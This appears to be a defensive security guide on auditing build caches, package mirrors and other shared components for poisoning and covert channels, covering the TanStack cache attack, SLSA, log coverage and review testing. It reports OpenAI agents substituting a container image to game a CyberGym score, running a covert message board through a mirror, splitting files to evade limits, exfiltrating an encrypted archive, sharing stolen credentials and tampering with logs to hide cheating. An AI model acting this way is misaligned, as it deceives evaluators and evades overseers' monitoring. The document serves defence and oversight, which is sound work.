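GitHub changed the cache about six weeks after the attack. Until then, it had given every workflow run a token that could both read and write the cache. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), published on 26 June, announced that a run now gets a read-only token if two conditions are both true:

- Someone who isn't a collaborator on the repository can trigger the event.
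- The run takes its execution context and its cache scope from the default branch.

The size workflow at TanStack met both conditions, so GitHub would now refuse its save. The new rules are:

| Event that starts the run | Access to the cache |
|---|---|
| `pull_request_target`, `issue_comment`, or `workflow_run` following a fork's pull request | Read-only on the default branch |
| `push`, `schedule`, `workflow_dispatch`, `repository_dispatch`, `delete`, `registry_package`, `page_build` | Read and write on the default branch |
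| Events that use another scope, such as `pull_request` and `release` | Read and write |

When a save is refused, GitHub's caching tool logs a warning and the job continues. A successful job therefore isn't evidence that the save went through, so an auditor who tests the restriction has to look for the warning or check the cache itself.

The change closes the route that the attacker used, but several others remain open. A workflow that starts on a push can still save to the main branch's cache, and the release workflow can still restore what it saved. If a test job on the main branch installs a malicious package, that package could poison the cache for the release. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* makes the general point that an allowed event doesn't make everything its workflow uses trustworthy. A scheduled job that runs text from public bug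 reports as commands would still give outsiders a way in.

GitHub also left read access to the cache unchanged. It warns in its documentation that a pull request from a fork can restore a cache and read any sensitive data in it. Here the writer is privileged and the reader is untrusted, which is the reverse of the TanStack problem. The auditor should check for both at the same time.

A read-only cache also doesn't stop a stranger's code from misusing the job's other privileges. GitHub (2026) addressed part of that problem on 18 June with version 7 of its checkout tool, which fetches a project's code at the start of a job. The new version blocks common patterns in which a privileged workflow fetches a fork's code. TanStack's size workflow specified version 6.0.2, so an auditor should check which version each workflow uses.

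The cache restriction applies to github.com and to GitHub with Data Residency. trackr.live notes that the announcement doesn't name a release of GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted edition, and advises its operators to check how their version behaves.

In a GitHub community discussion about isolating caches, one participant asked for finer trust controls and a way to see where a restored cache came from. On 15 July, GitHub added support for a "cache-mode" setting to the code of its caching tool. An auditor should check that the setting is available before relying on it.

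### An outside image under a trusted name

In July, OpenAI's agents opened a similar path by using a flaw in Artifactory to store an image from an outside account under a trusted name. The name belonged to an image that OpenAI used in CyberGym, a cybersecurity evaluation.

According to OpenAI, the agent made the substitution while trying to complete its assigned task of breaking into a target container. If OpenAI's systems had created or restarted that target, they could have fetched the agent's image from the cache and run it automatically. The agent could then have run commands on the target and completed the task without breaking in.

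The least trusted writer was an agent with no permission to publish an image under that name, and the reader was the system that started the evaluation's containers. People who used the results also relied on the image, because a successful substitution would have produced a misleading score.

As far as OpenAI could tell, no other workload fetched or ran the image, but at TanStack the workload that read the written data did so less than eight hours after the write. The difference may depend only on whether a container happened to restart, so the auditor should flag such a path even if nothing has used it yet.

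The flaw also shows that an auditor can't find every problem by reviewing permissions. The team's registry accepts images under any name because somebody gave the outside builds too much access, and a review of the access policy could reveal that. No such review would have revealed the fault in OpenAI's cache, which was in how it matched names to contents.

### What SLSA requires of caches

The current version of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), version 1.2, covers caches at Level 3 of its three build levels. The build platform must make it impossible for one build to put false entries into a cache that another build uses, and a build's output must be the same whether or not it uses the cache. This applies even to two builds in the same project, so a platform can't meet the requirement just by keeping its customers' builds apart.

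In the first of the specification's two examples of cache failure, the cache identifies a compiled file only by a hash of its source code. An attacker compiles the official source with an option that replaces a password check with "true". A later build looks up the same source and receives the version without the check. The fix is to compute the cache key from every input, including the compiler and its options.

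Complete keys are hard to achieve. Nx lists shared configuration files, environment files and generated code among the inputs that build tools most often read but leave out of the hash.

In SLSA's second example, the key covers everything, but the build can write to the cache directly. The attacker sees which key a legitimate build used and stores a malicious file under it. A better key can't prevent this, so the specification also requires either that only the platform's trusted control software can write to the cache or that each entry has its own Level 3 provenance.

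A shared remote cache that accepts uploads from builds, as Bazel's does, fails this requirement unless every entry has such provenance. VirtusLab's *Securing a Shared Remote Cache* identifies the dangerous part of a Bazel cache as the record of which output belongs to which action. A writer who can change that record can attach a chosen file to a legitimate action, and later builds will use it. The cache also stores files under hashes of their own contents, but a malicious file there is normally harmless because nothing refers to it.

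Letting only the continuous-integration system write to the cache reduces the number of writers but probably doesn't satisfy SLSA. The system's machines run build steps that the project defines, so they are not part of the platform's control software. A compromised build on the main branch could still poison the next one through the cache. GitHub's cache still has this weakness after the June change, because workflows on the same branch can write entries for one another. A service could meet SLSA's requirement if it ran each action itself, in isolation, and accepted no uploads from builds.

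A valid claim to Level 3 may still not cover every cache. The specification allows a build to call a remote execution service outside the platform's trust boundary, because Level 3 protects a well-intentioned build but doesn't stop a project from building in a risky way. A project's own remote cache may also fall outside the boundary.

To assess a platform, the auditor can use SLSA's questions about which caches the builds can reach, how entries get into them, and what validates the contents before use. Fluid Attacks' *SLSA compliance* gives the kind of answer an auditor needs, because it names the machines where builds share a persistent store with earlier builds on the same machine. The company says that on its other machines, earlier builds have no influence on later ones.

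### The case for sharing anyway

Barring trusted jobs from reading anything less trusted jobs wrote would lose some of the time and money that shared caches save. GitHub concedes that its restriction makes caching worse for a small set of workflows. Nx argues for keeping the cache on and dividing write access by branch, though it sells a hosted cache that does this.

The argument is strong against turning off every cache, but much weaker against cutting only the path that reaches the release job. Suppose the made-up team runs 400 outside builds and 20 releases a month, and the cache saves ten minutes each time, or 70 hours in total. If the release job stopped using the cache, the team would lose 200 minutes, about 5% of that saving. Releases may save more than an average build, so a real team would need to time its own release job with and without the cache.

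Running a release without a cache may also be easier than its owners expect. GitHub advises that a job should always be able to download or regenerate its files if no cache is available. If a release fails without the cache, the team is relying on the cache as a source of files and should know where those files came from.

Some developers have decided that the time caching saves isn't worth the risk for sensitive jobs. Stillhammer's *Disable automatic caching for sensitive events* (2026) describes an August change to setup-uv, a tool that installs the Python package manager uv in GitHub jobs. The tool no longer caches automatically for releases, tag pushes, `pull_request_target` or `workflow_run`. Ordinary pushes to a branch still use the cache, and a project can turn caching back on for the sensitive events. An auditor should look for that override, because it can again let cache writes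 from less trusted jobs reach the release job.

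## Testing whether anyone reviews the writes

The team's record for its package mirror is complete except for the name of a reviewer. The team also knows that a stranger's code can reach its release job through the build cache and the container registry. Until it closes those paths, its only protection is that somebody might notice a bad entry in time.

Keeping a log of writes doesn't make it likely that anyone reviews them. The auditor has to check what the log records about a particular write, and then find out whether anyone would have looked at that record.

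### A five-step scale

| Step | What exists | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No record of the write | A search of every log for a test write, with no result |
| 2 | A record without the writer's identity | The log entry, showing a shared login or none |
| 3 | A record with the writer's identity but without the name or content of what it wrote | The log entry, showing the job but not the file |
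| 4 | A complete record that nobody examines | The log entry and a copy of the file, but no dated review |
| 5 | A complete record with a named reviewer and a known response | The reviewer's notes from recent weeks, and a written rule on whom to tell and who may stop the workload |

To classify a component, the auditor makes one harmless write with each operation that can change it, then asks the log's owner to find the entries for those writes. The auditor tells the owner the time and the component but not which workload made the writes, because a real investigator wouldn't know that either. If the owner can identify the workload and produce the content it wrote, the record is complete. A file name alone isn't enough if the workload could later overwrite the file.

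A component belongs at the step of its most poorly recorded operation. A mirror that records uploads in full but lets anyone create a directory without logging in belongs at step 2, because a workload could leave a message by creating a directory instead of uploading a file.

Somebody may also read an incomplete log every morning. The component still belongs at step 2 or 3, but the auditor should record the reviewer's name, because adding a missing field to a log is easier than getting someone to read it.

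### What the logs record by default

Amazon's cloud logs activity through a service called CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail does not by default log uploads, downloads or deletions of individual objects in S3, Amazon's object store. An operator can turn on this logging for an extra charge and limit it to certain operations.

AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail* explains that CloudTrail's Event history never shows uploads, even when object-level logging is on. The operator has to query the stored logs to see them, and an auditor who checks only Event history will miss them.

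Google's object store is similar. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* distinguishes Admin Activity logs, which are always on and cover changes such as creating a bucket, from Data Access logs, which cover creating or deleting an object and are off until someone enables them. Even when enabled, Data Access logs don't track access to public objects. The basic role for viewing logs doesn't give access to Data Access logs, so a named reviewer with only that role could check every day and never see an upload.

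So ordinary uploads to either store are at step 1 by default. It is reasonable to leave object logging off to save money, since the volume can be high. But the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) warned that it is very hard to predict which events will matter later, and that nobody can work out afterwards what an unlogged event would have revealed. A sensible compromise is to log writes to buckets shared by more than one kind of workload.

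Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, lets the operator choose one of four audit levels for each kind of request. "None" logs nothing. "Metadata" logs who did what to which object and when. "Request" adds the content the workload submitted, and "RequestResponse" also adds the reply. If a workload hides a message in a configuration object, the Metadata level records who wrote it but not the text, which leaves the operator at step 3.

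For package mirrors and network filesystems, a test write is more reliable than a manual because what they log depends heavily on the installation. On a mirror, the auditor should check that the request log includes directory creation and refused requests, and that it shows the workload's address rather than an intervening proxy's. On a network filesystem, a workload writes to what looks like an ordinary folder, and the server may log only that a machine attached the volume. The auditor has to ask for a log of individual file operations and check whether it includes the test write.

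### Whether GitHub logged the TanStack write

trackr.live claims that GitHub's audit log never recorded the cache write that made the TanStack attack possible. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* supports the claim. In the version for the self-hosted Enterprise Server, the category for the Actions cache contains a single event, which is a deletion through GitHub's programming interface. The entry for a deletion includes the account responsible and the cache's key and scope. The category has no event for saving a cache.

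This claim is inferred from documentation, since trackr.live doesn't report having examined TanStack's own log, but it is very probably correct. If TanStack used the API to delete the poisoned entries, its audit log would record the deletions but not the attack.

GitHub keeps a list of current cache entries. According to trackr.live, the list gives each entry's key, branch, size, creation time and time of last use, but not the account, workflow run or commit that created it. This puts the cache at step 2. The poisoned entry looked like any other entry on the main branch.

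trackr.live recommends saving a copy of the list at regular intervals, looking for new entries under the keys that matter, and comparing their creation times with the workflow runs active at that moment. This can produce a suspect, but if several runs overlapped, it may not identify the right one. Monitoring software on the build machine could settle the matter if it captured the upload.

An operator can also search the run logs for the warnings GitHub now logs when it refuses a save, though ordinary workflows will trigger some of them. GitHub still documents no audit event for a successful save.

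### One token and a thousand workloads

Suppose 1,000 workloads share one token, and a mirror's log shows that the token created a suspicious directory at 14:05. With nothing else to go on, the chance of picking the right workload is 0.1%. Other records can narrow the search. The job scheduler shows that 40 of the workloads were running at 14:05, and the network address in the log belongs to a machine that was hosting eight of them. If a responder needs 15 minutes to check one workload, the work looks like this:

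| What the responder knows | Possible writers | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| The shared token | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| The token and the time | 40 | 10 hours |
| The token, the time and the machine | 8 | 2 hours |
| A token that only one workload holds | 1 | 15 minutes |

The middle rows depend on the mirror and the scheduler having matching clocks and keeping their logs long enough. The last row depends on no workload having stolen another's token.

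A shared token also gives staff a reason to delay responding, because revoking it to stop one suspect workload would cut off 999 others.

The workloads' own records can sometimes fill the gap, as the agents' transcripts did for OpenAI's July message board. That works only if the operator keeps full transcripts, and an ordinary build doesn't produce a transcript.

Labels can also help if the writer is honest. Google Cloud lets a request carry up to four custom labels, such as a job name, which then appear in the audit log. The sender chooses the labels, so an untrusted workload could give another job's name. The TanStack attacker similarly put a false author name, "claude", on a commit. trackr.live therefore advises identifying accounts by GitHub's permanent account number rather than by display name.

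Each label can hold 1,200 characters, so one request can put 4,800 characters of a workload's own text into the log. An auditor who recommends labels should add the log to the list of components that the workload can write to.

### What a record has to contain

From 1983, the US Defense Department graded computer systems against its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, in classes that rose from D to A1. According to the National Computer Security Center, systems in class C2 and above had to record each event's time and type, the user responsible, whether it succeeded, and the name of any object involved. Systems in class B2 and above also had to be able to audit events that might use a covert storage channel.

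Shieh and Gligor (1990) argued in *Auditing the use of covert storage channels in secure systems* that an audit system built to meet only the minimum requirement would miss many uses of these channels. They thought such systems needed major design changes.

Gligor later explained in the guide to covert channels that, to recognise a channel in use, a reviewer has to know which attribute an operation changed or revealed, and that the usual audit record has no field for this. For example, when the team's mirror logs a successful download, a workload could have used that download to send a message through the download count, a file name or the free disk space, and the log entry would look the same in each case.

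Errors are easier to interpret than successful writes. If a workload fails to create a directory because the name is taken, a reviewer knows the workload has learned that the directory exists. Successfully creating a directory is ambiguous because it adds a name for others to find, and the workload also learns that nobody had used that name. A reviewer can't tell from the log entry alone whether the workload was sending or receiving information.

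Gligor's guide calls for a record of every operation that changes or reveals a channel's attribute. The record should identify the attribute, the sender and the receiver. Users should not be able to evade this recording, and reviewers should not mistake innocent activity for a channel.

Today's logs supply only part of this. Once an operator turns on Data Access logs, Google Cloud can record who created an object and who listed the bucket. But it classes creating as a write and listing as a read, so an operator who enables only the write logs will see senders and no receivers. EngFlow's *Audit log schema*, which describes the log of a hosted build cache, includes a sample log entry for a cache lookup that returned "NOT_FOUND". It includes the user's email and network address but not the name of the cache entry. The auditor should check whether the log entry for an upload also omits the name,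 which would put the cache at step 3.

The missing attribute matters little when a message is in a file or a directory name, because a complete record would show the text. It matters much more for download counts and free disk space, which a workload can change without choosing any text.

Shieh and Gligor also described an audit tool for Secure Xenix that had been running since July 1989. In their experiments, it detected every use of a storage channel and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that better records make detection possible, but it comes from the tool's designers and concerns one operating system. In his guide, Gligor presents auditing as a way to handle channels that analysts already know about, and says it is impractical for some timing channels.

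Even a complete record may not reveal the message, because a writer can encrypt it first. Gligor notes that a reviewer generally can't distinguish information from noise, except for a constant stream of zeros or ones. Instead of trying to decode a write, reviewers will do better to ask who made it and whether it served an ordinary purpose for that workload.

The auditor should also check that writers can't alter the record. OpenAI found that models in training sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

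A system could have met the American criteria without having a reviewer for covert channels. Gligor points out that the criteria required only the ability to audit these channels, so a system could pass at step 4. Class B3 systems also had to notify the security administrator immediately when suspicious events passed a threshold and, if the events continued, take the least disruptive action that would stop them.

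### The seeded-write test

Logs and job descriptions can show that a component nominally has a reviewer. To test the review itself, the auditor has to place a seeded write (a harmless marked entry) and wait to see whether the reviewer notices it.

1. Get written permission from the component's owner and from a senior person outside the response team, who keeps a description of the entry and can call off any response. Don't tell the reviewer or the on-call staff the date.
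2. From the least trusted workload that can write to the component, create an entry under a new name. It should contain no secrets or code and replace nothing.
3. From a second workload, try to read the entry, and check whether the log records that read.
4. Record how long it takes a reviewer to notice the entry.
5. Record how long it takes until someone able to stop the workload is told.
6. On an agreed date, end the test, remove the entry, and show the reviewer what the log contained.

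The team put a contact name in its test entries for the inventory. A random code is better for testing review, because a reviewer who saw a name would know the entry was a test. The entry should still look out of place, since a reviewer could reasonably ignore one that resembles an ordinary package.

OpenAI's agents learned from other agents' notes that they could communicate through shared infrastructure, and a realistic message from an auditor might teach agents the same thing. In any component that agents can read, the auditor should use a meaningless string that doesn't prompt a reply as the marker, and should avoid placing it during a training run.

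The two times need separate measurements because noticing a write doesn't stop the workload, as OpenAI's response to its June alert showed.

How soon a review needs to happen depends on what the channel could leak. In Gligor's example, a 64-bit encryption key stays useful for an eight-hour session. A channel carrying only 0.1 bits per second could leak it in just under 11 minutes, so a daily review would come too late. A channel carrying 10,000 bits per second would need an hour to leak 18 satellite images from a collection of 10,000, and Gligor thought a later review would very probably catch such prolonged use. A build cache needs to be reviewed before the next release, which at TanStack came within eight hours.

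A single unnoticed marker is weak evidence that nobody reviews the writes. A reviewer who examines one entry in ten, chosen at random, has a 90% chance of missing it. If the reviewer has a probability *p* of noticing each of *n* markers, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.1, the auditor would need 22 markers to reach 90%. Several small tests over a few months are more informative than one, and they make it harder for staff to guess when a test is under way. OpenAI plans to use automated probes to test regularly whether its controls work, and an operator could schedule seeded writes in the same way.

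### The team's results

The team placed each component on the scale, counted a week's writes, and left one marker in each component for 14 days:

| Component | Step | Writes in a week | Writes traceable to one workload | Marker noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | 2 | 12,000 | 0 | No |
| Build cache | 3 | 6,000 | 6,000 | No |
| Container registry | 2 | 110 | 10 | No |
| Training volume | 1 | 4,000 | 0 | No |
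| Checkpoint bucket | 1 | 290 | 0 | No |
| Experiment tracker | 4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | No |
| Job queue | 5 | 200 | 200 | After 3 hours |
| Log store | 4 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | After 2 days, by chance |

The marker in the job queue was the title of a harmless outside contribution. The platform engineer, who checks new jobs every morning and can cancel them, noticed it and could have stopped the workload. In the log store, an engineer looking into a failed job saw the marker, thought it odd and carried on. This did not count as a review, because nobody who could stop the workload heard about it.

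Three measures summarise the results:

- **Share of components reviewed** is the number at step 5 divided by the number in the inventory. For the team, this is 1/8, or 12.5%.
- **Share of writes attributable** is the number of writes that the records tie to one workload, divided by all writes. Leaving out the log store, this is 8,610/25,000, or about 34%.
- **Median time to review** is the middle value of the times from each seeded write until a reviewer noticed it, counting unnoticed markers as longer than the test. For the team, it is more than 14 days.

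Each measure can mislead. Including the log store would raise the share of attributable writes to 99% with no other change, because all two million of its lines carry a job's name. It is better to report very busy components separately. The training volume and checkpoint bucket had no logs, so the team counted their writes by comparing daily file listings. This misses any file that a workload created and deleted on the same day, so the true share may be below 34%.

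The median would fall to three hours if the team counted only the marker its reviewer noticed. The share of components reviewed gives every component equal weight, although the build cache and container registry lead straight to the release job and the job queue's marker was only a title. The team should keep the table and report the three figures alongside it.

### Automated review

Reviewers can't read every entry in a large cache. OpenAI's copy of the July cache held about 20 million entries, and a person reading one name per second would need almost 700 eight-hour days to read them all. Random sampling would have worked there because the messages were so common, but it works badly for finding a single poisoned file. If the team's build cache receives 6,000 entries in a week and one is poisoned, a reviewer who samples 50 has less than a 1% chance of picking it.

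A program can check every entry, but what it can detect depends on whether it reads names, contents, or both. In a build cache the names are hashes, so a monitor that reads only names can't tell a poisoned output from a good one. A monitor that reads only file contents would miss a message in a directory name. Reading both may not be enough if the contents are encrypted. One agent took a private 16 MB archive from Hugging Face, encrypted it, and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. A monitor could have flagged the parts as unusual but could not have read them.

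False alarms are the other main problem, because suspicious writes are normally rare. Suppose five of the team's 25,000 weekly writes are suspicious, and a monitor catches four of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 254 alerts a week, of which four are real. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in the first hundred alerts may well stop reading them.

trackr.live expects this problem with GitHub's cache. Trusted workflows constantly create new entries on the main branch, and programs that update dependencies automatically can add dozens of harmless changes a day. The cache list doesn't name the account behind an entry, so a monitor can't filter these programs out without first matching each entry to a workflow run. trackr.live recommends learning which workflows normally write which keys, and how often, before setting an alert threshold. It also warns that a team which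 blocks unexpected network connections before listing the legitimate ones will be woken at night by harmless changes and will turn the tool off.

OpenAI is monitoring the writers as well as the infrastructure, and is extending its reasoning monitors towards every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is the kind of known response that step 5 requires, because staff know in advance what to do when they are unsure.

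OpenAI estimates in retrospect that its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear how many other pages the team would have had to deal with. Still, the estimate makes it plausible that an agent's reasoning can reveal a problem sooner than unusual infrastructure activity does.

Some workloads, such as the team's builds of outside contributions, have no agent reasoning to monitor. For their writes, the team needs a reviewer for the build cache itself.

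## Choosing what to fix and with which control

The team can't fix everything at once, so it needs to decide what to fix first and then find a control for each finding that it has the resources to implement.

### Ranking the findings

An auditor can score each component from 1 to 3 on four factors:

- **Reach** is the number of kinds of writer multiplied by the number of kinds of reader. A group of staff counts as a reader if it acts on the entries. A product of up to 2 scores 1, from 3 to 5 scores 2, and 6 or more scores 3.
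- **Trust gap** scores 1 if the least trusted writer can only leave messages, 2 if it can influence a decision, and 3 if it can supply something that a more trusted workload will run.
- **Capacity and persistence** scores 1 for a short phrase that soon disappears, 2 for text that stays, and 3 for whole files that stay.
- **Review** scores 1 for a component at step 5 of the review scale, 2 at steps 3 and 4, and 3 at steps 1 and 2.

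Multiplying the four scores gives a number to sort by. Multiplication suits the problem because a low score on one factor makes the others matter less. For example, a path into the release job is less urgent if somebody checks every entry before the next release. But the result is only useful for ranking, so a score of 54 doesn't mean twice the danger of 27.

| Component | Reach (writers × readers) | Trust gap | Capacity and persistence | Review | Product |
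|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container registry | 3 (2 × 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
| Training volume | 2 (2 × 2) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| Build cache | 2 (2 × 2) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| Checkpoint bucket | 1 (1 × 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Package mirror | 3 (3 × 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Experiment tracker | 2 (2 × 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Log store | 2 (3 × 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Job queue | 1 (2 × 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

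The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so a second method is a useful check on the order. Adding the scores gives the same order here, except that the build cache and the checkpoint bucket tie.

The bucket ranks high because an agent could reach it through a pickle file on the training volume, which is the only path to it. If the team closes that path, the bucket's trust gap falls to 1 and its product to 9, so the team should fix the volume before working on the bucket.

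The mirror ranks fifth because the team assumes that no agent can put a file of its own choosing there. The team bases this assumption on a single refused upload. OpenAI's agents got past a similar limit by using a flaw in Artifactory to store an outside image under a trusted name. If an agent could do the same with a package on the team's mirror, the trust gap and capacity scores would both rise to 3, and the mirror's product would rise from 18 to 81, level with the registry. The team should spend an afternoon trying other ways to upload before arguing about the scores.

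### How much a component can carry

The capacity scores are rough. Older work on covert channels measured capacity in bits per second, and Gligor gives a simple formula for a channel that passes one bit at a time:

bits per second = 1 / (*T*r + *T*s + 2*T*cs)

Here *T*s is the average time the writer takes to make a change, and *T*r is the time the reader takes to detect it and prepare for the next one. *T*cs is the time the computer takes to switch between the two programs, which it does twice per bit. For a channel through Secure Xenix's table of files in use, these times were 3.05, 12.1 and 3 milliseconds, which gives about 47 bits per second. The calculation assumes that nobody else is using the system, because it is meant to find the channel's maximum rate.

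Under the guidance that came with the US criteria for trusted systems, designers should eliminate covert channels above 0.1 bits per second where possible, and slow any they couldn't eliminate to 1 bit per second or less. They should be able to audit any channel above 0.1 bits per second and could ignore slower ones.

Gligor doubted that these limits suited every system. He suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for a 64-bit key that stays useful for eight hours, since leaking the whole key at that rate would take almost nine. He also thought that 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a system that handled only Secret and Top Secret information and couldn't leak it below the Secret level.

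The data rate of OpenAI's July message board was far above all but the loosest of these limits. Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, roughly one every six seconds. Assuming each held 200 bytes, the board carried about 260 bits per second.

That figure is probably much too low, because the agents split each file across many directory names. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1.12 million separate entries between 7 and 13 July, or 2.6 per second. The file pieces they quote are around 200 characters long. If every entry were that long, the board would have carried about 4,100 bits per second at eight bits per character. The agents generally encoded files with a 64-character alphabet, which holds only six bits per character, so about 3,100 is more realistic. These figures are averages of what the agents sent, and the server could presumably have carried more.

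A low-capacity channel is still a concern when the message can be as short as a password. On 10 July, according to OpenAI, an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Another agent later used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. A 40-character credential (320 bits) would take just over five minutes to send at the criteria's upper limit of 1 bit per second, and 53 minutes at 0.1 bits per second.

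A channel's capacity is a good guide to whether someone could copy a trained model through it, but not to whether someone could leak a secret. For secrets, the auditor should compare how long a leak would take with how long the secret stays valid.

Persistence also matters because it lets agents communicate without running at the same time. An agent can read a directory name days after the agent that wrote it has stopped. A component that holds only one short phrase but keeps it for a month may be more useful to agents than a faster channel that works only while both agents are running.

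### Removing the write

The most thorough control is to stop the workload from changing the component at all. For a package mirror, a trusted job can download an approved set of packages in advance, and other workloads can then fetch only those packages. The mirror no longer fetches anything new for them, so their downloads don't add entries. The team must also turn off directory creation, the caching of "not found" responses and visible download counts.

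The main drawback is the work of approving packages. If the team's workloads need 30 new packages a week and each takes ten minutes to check, somebody will spend five hours a week checking them. Some jobs will also fail while their packages await approval.

Leaving a necessary package out of the approved set could also encourage AI agents to behave in the way the set is meant to prevent, because an agent that can't finish its task by the intended route has more reason to look for another. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model in its internal tests. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The team should check that each task is possible with the packages provided.

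Another option is to build the packages into the container image before the run starts. The workload then doesn't need a mirror, which removes the download channel. But the team has to rebuild and store a new image whenever the package list changes, and it depends more on the container registry, which is already at the top of its ranking. It would make sense to fix the registry first.

Workloads that need to download packages while they run can still do the downloading and the riskier work in separate phases. *Package Manager Sandboxing* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux that Nesbitt helps maintain, is splitting installation into a fetch phase and an install phase. The fetch phase has network access and writable caches, while the install phase runs offline with read-only caches. Code that runs during the install phase can use what the fetch phase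 downloaded but can't leave anything in those caches for the next installation.

opam, the package manager for the OCaml language, has worked similarly since 2018. It downloads packages outside its sandbox, then runs their build and install commands without network access. On Linux, those commands can write only to the build directory.

According to Homebrew's release notes, sandboxing "cannot make untrusted software safe to run". Vendors' `.pkg` installers still run outside the sandbox, and an installed program has all the privileges of the person who starts it. Nesbitt adds that somebody still has to validate what the confined phase produces. The files an installation leaves behind therefore belong in the auditor's inventory even if the cache was read-only.

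Protection can also depend on the operating system. opam runs without a sandbox on Windows, and Swift's package manager has one on macOS but not on Linux. The auditor should repeat the test writes on each operating system the team uses.

### Ending the sharing

If several workloads have to write, the team can give each a separate place to write. The strictest version is a new cache for each run, which the operator deletes afterwards. This stops one run from leaving anything in the cache for another, but it also prevents the reuse that caches exist for. The team's build cache saves 70 hours a month, and nearly all of that saving would disappear.

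A separate cache for each trust level would add much less build time. Outside builds would share one cache and release jobs another, so an outside build could no longer supply a file to a release. Releases would lose at most the 200 minutes a month they currently save, and the caches would take some extra disk space. Outside builds could still poison one another's results, which might let a bad change pass its tests, so the release job should run the tests again.

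Separate caches for each trust level don't help when workloads at the same level are supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's July board, which makes roughly 1.4 million possible pairs of sender and receiver. If each group of ten agents had its own mirror, there would be only 10,800 pairs, and an agent that found something useful could tell nine others instead of 1,199. Agents in the same group could still exchange messages, but a large collective effort like the Hugging Face attack would be much harder to organise.

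Separation doesn't always require full copies, such as 120 separate mirrors. Gligor observes that dividing memory into fixed shares can waste it, because one group's share may sit idle while another group runs out. Dividing names can take far fewer resources. In Unix, designers could give each security level its own set of names for the objects that programs use to communicate, without a significant loss of speed. A mirror could similarly keep one copy of each package on disk but show each run only its own directories and downloads. Agents might still learn something from how quickly a package arrived, but they would lose the listing that made the board convenient.

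Deleting a cache removes everything a workload saved only if the workload couldn't write anywhere else. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm packages in September 2025. According to Nesbitt, it also added a command to the settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That command remained after the victim cleared the package cache. To start each run afresh, an operator has to reset home directories and settings files too, and discarding the whole machine is usually simpler.

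### Limiting what a write can say or do

When a component has to pass writes from less trusted workloads to more trusted ones, the team can limit which entries the more trusted workloads will accept.

For files that don't change, the reader can keep a list of expected content hashes and reject anything that doesn't match. For example, the team's release job could request its build image by hash instead of by tag, so that an outside build could move the tag without affecting the release. This takes little work, since somebody only has to update the hash each time the image changes. But it doesn't work for a new build output, because nobody knows the correct hash until a trusted machine has built it. It also doesn't stop agents from leaving messages, since an agent can still create a directory that no reader ever installs.

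Signed promotion covers new files. Less trusted workloads write to a holding area, and a separate process checks each file, signs it and copies it to the trusted area. The trusted workload accepts only signed files. Suppose three of the registry's 110 weekly images need promotion and each check takes 20 minutes. The team would spend an hour a week on checks, and a new image might wait until the next day.

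A signature protects a file only if the writer can't access the signing key and the reader checks the signature. After one of OpenAI's agents accidentally impersonated another, the agents began signing important messages. Wijk and colleagues found 19 agents with published keys and 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. They also found an agent that acted on a signed message without verifying the signature. Even a valid signature shows only that the key's holder approved the file, so the protection is no better than the check before signing.

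Restricting directory names makes it harder to write messages in them. The team's mirror could refuse any directory whose name doesn't match a real package. This is easy to do, though it may break an unusual tool. Agents could still send signals by choosing which packages to download, as jobs A and B did, but they could no longer write in plain English.

Limits on length or speed are weaker controls. OpenAI's agents got around a character limit by splitting files. If the team allowed each agent ten new names an hour, at up to 200 characters each, an agent could still send fifty 40-character passwords an hour.

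Older systems had other ways to slow a channel, and Gligor gives some figures for their cost:

| Method | Effect on the channel | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give out identification numbers in random order | Can reduce a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second to almost nothing | Negligible |
| Run extra programs that make random changes | Removes up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity | Slows the whole system |
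| Delay error messages such as "disk full" | Slows any signal that depends on the error | Little in normal use, because such errors are rare |

Delaying the "name already in use" error on the team's mirror would slow agents that test for one another's directories and would seldom affect anyone else. Delaying every download to hide the download counts would slow all ordinary work, so it would be better to remove the counts from search results. Random changes wouldn't help much against plain text. Removing 75% of the July board's traffic would still have left roughly 800 bits per second, enough to send a password every half-second.

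### Making writes visible

The controls in this group make a write easier to find and trace, but they don't prevent it. They are useful when a component has to stay writable, and for checking whether the other controls are working.

The team can start by replacing its shared login with a separate token for each run. The program that launches a job issues the token, which expires when the job ends. The server should also refuse any request without a token, because removing the shared login didn't stop agents from writing to OpenAI's rebuilt server. OpenAI says that on 9 July the server issued them anonymous access tokens valid for a year.

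Separate tokens take some engineering, because the launcher has to issue thousands of them reliably and some tools can't renew a token during a long run. Actions taken with a stolen token will also be traced to the wrong workload. This is a concern with agents that post credentials for one another to use, so the server should tie each token to the machine that received it.

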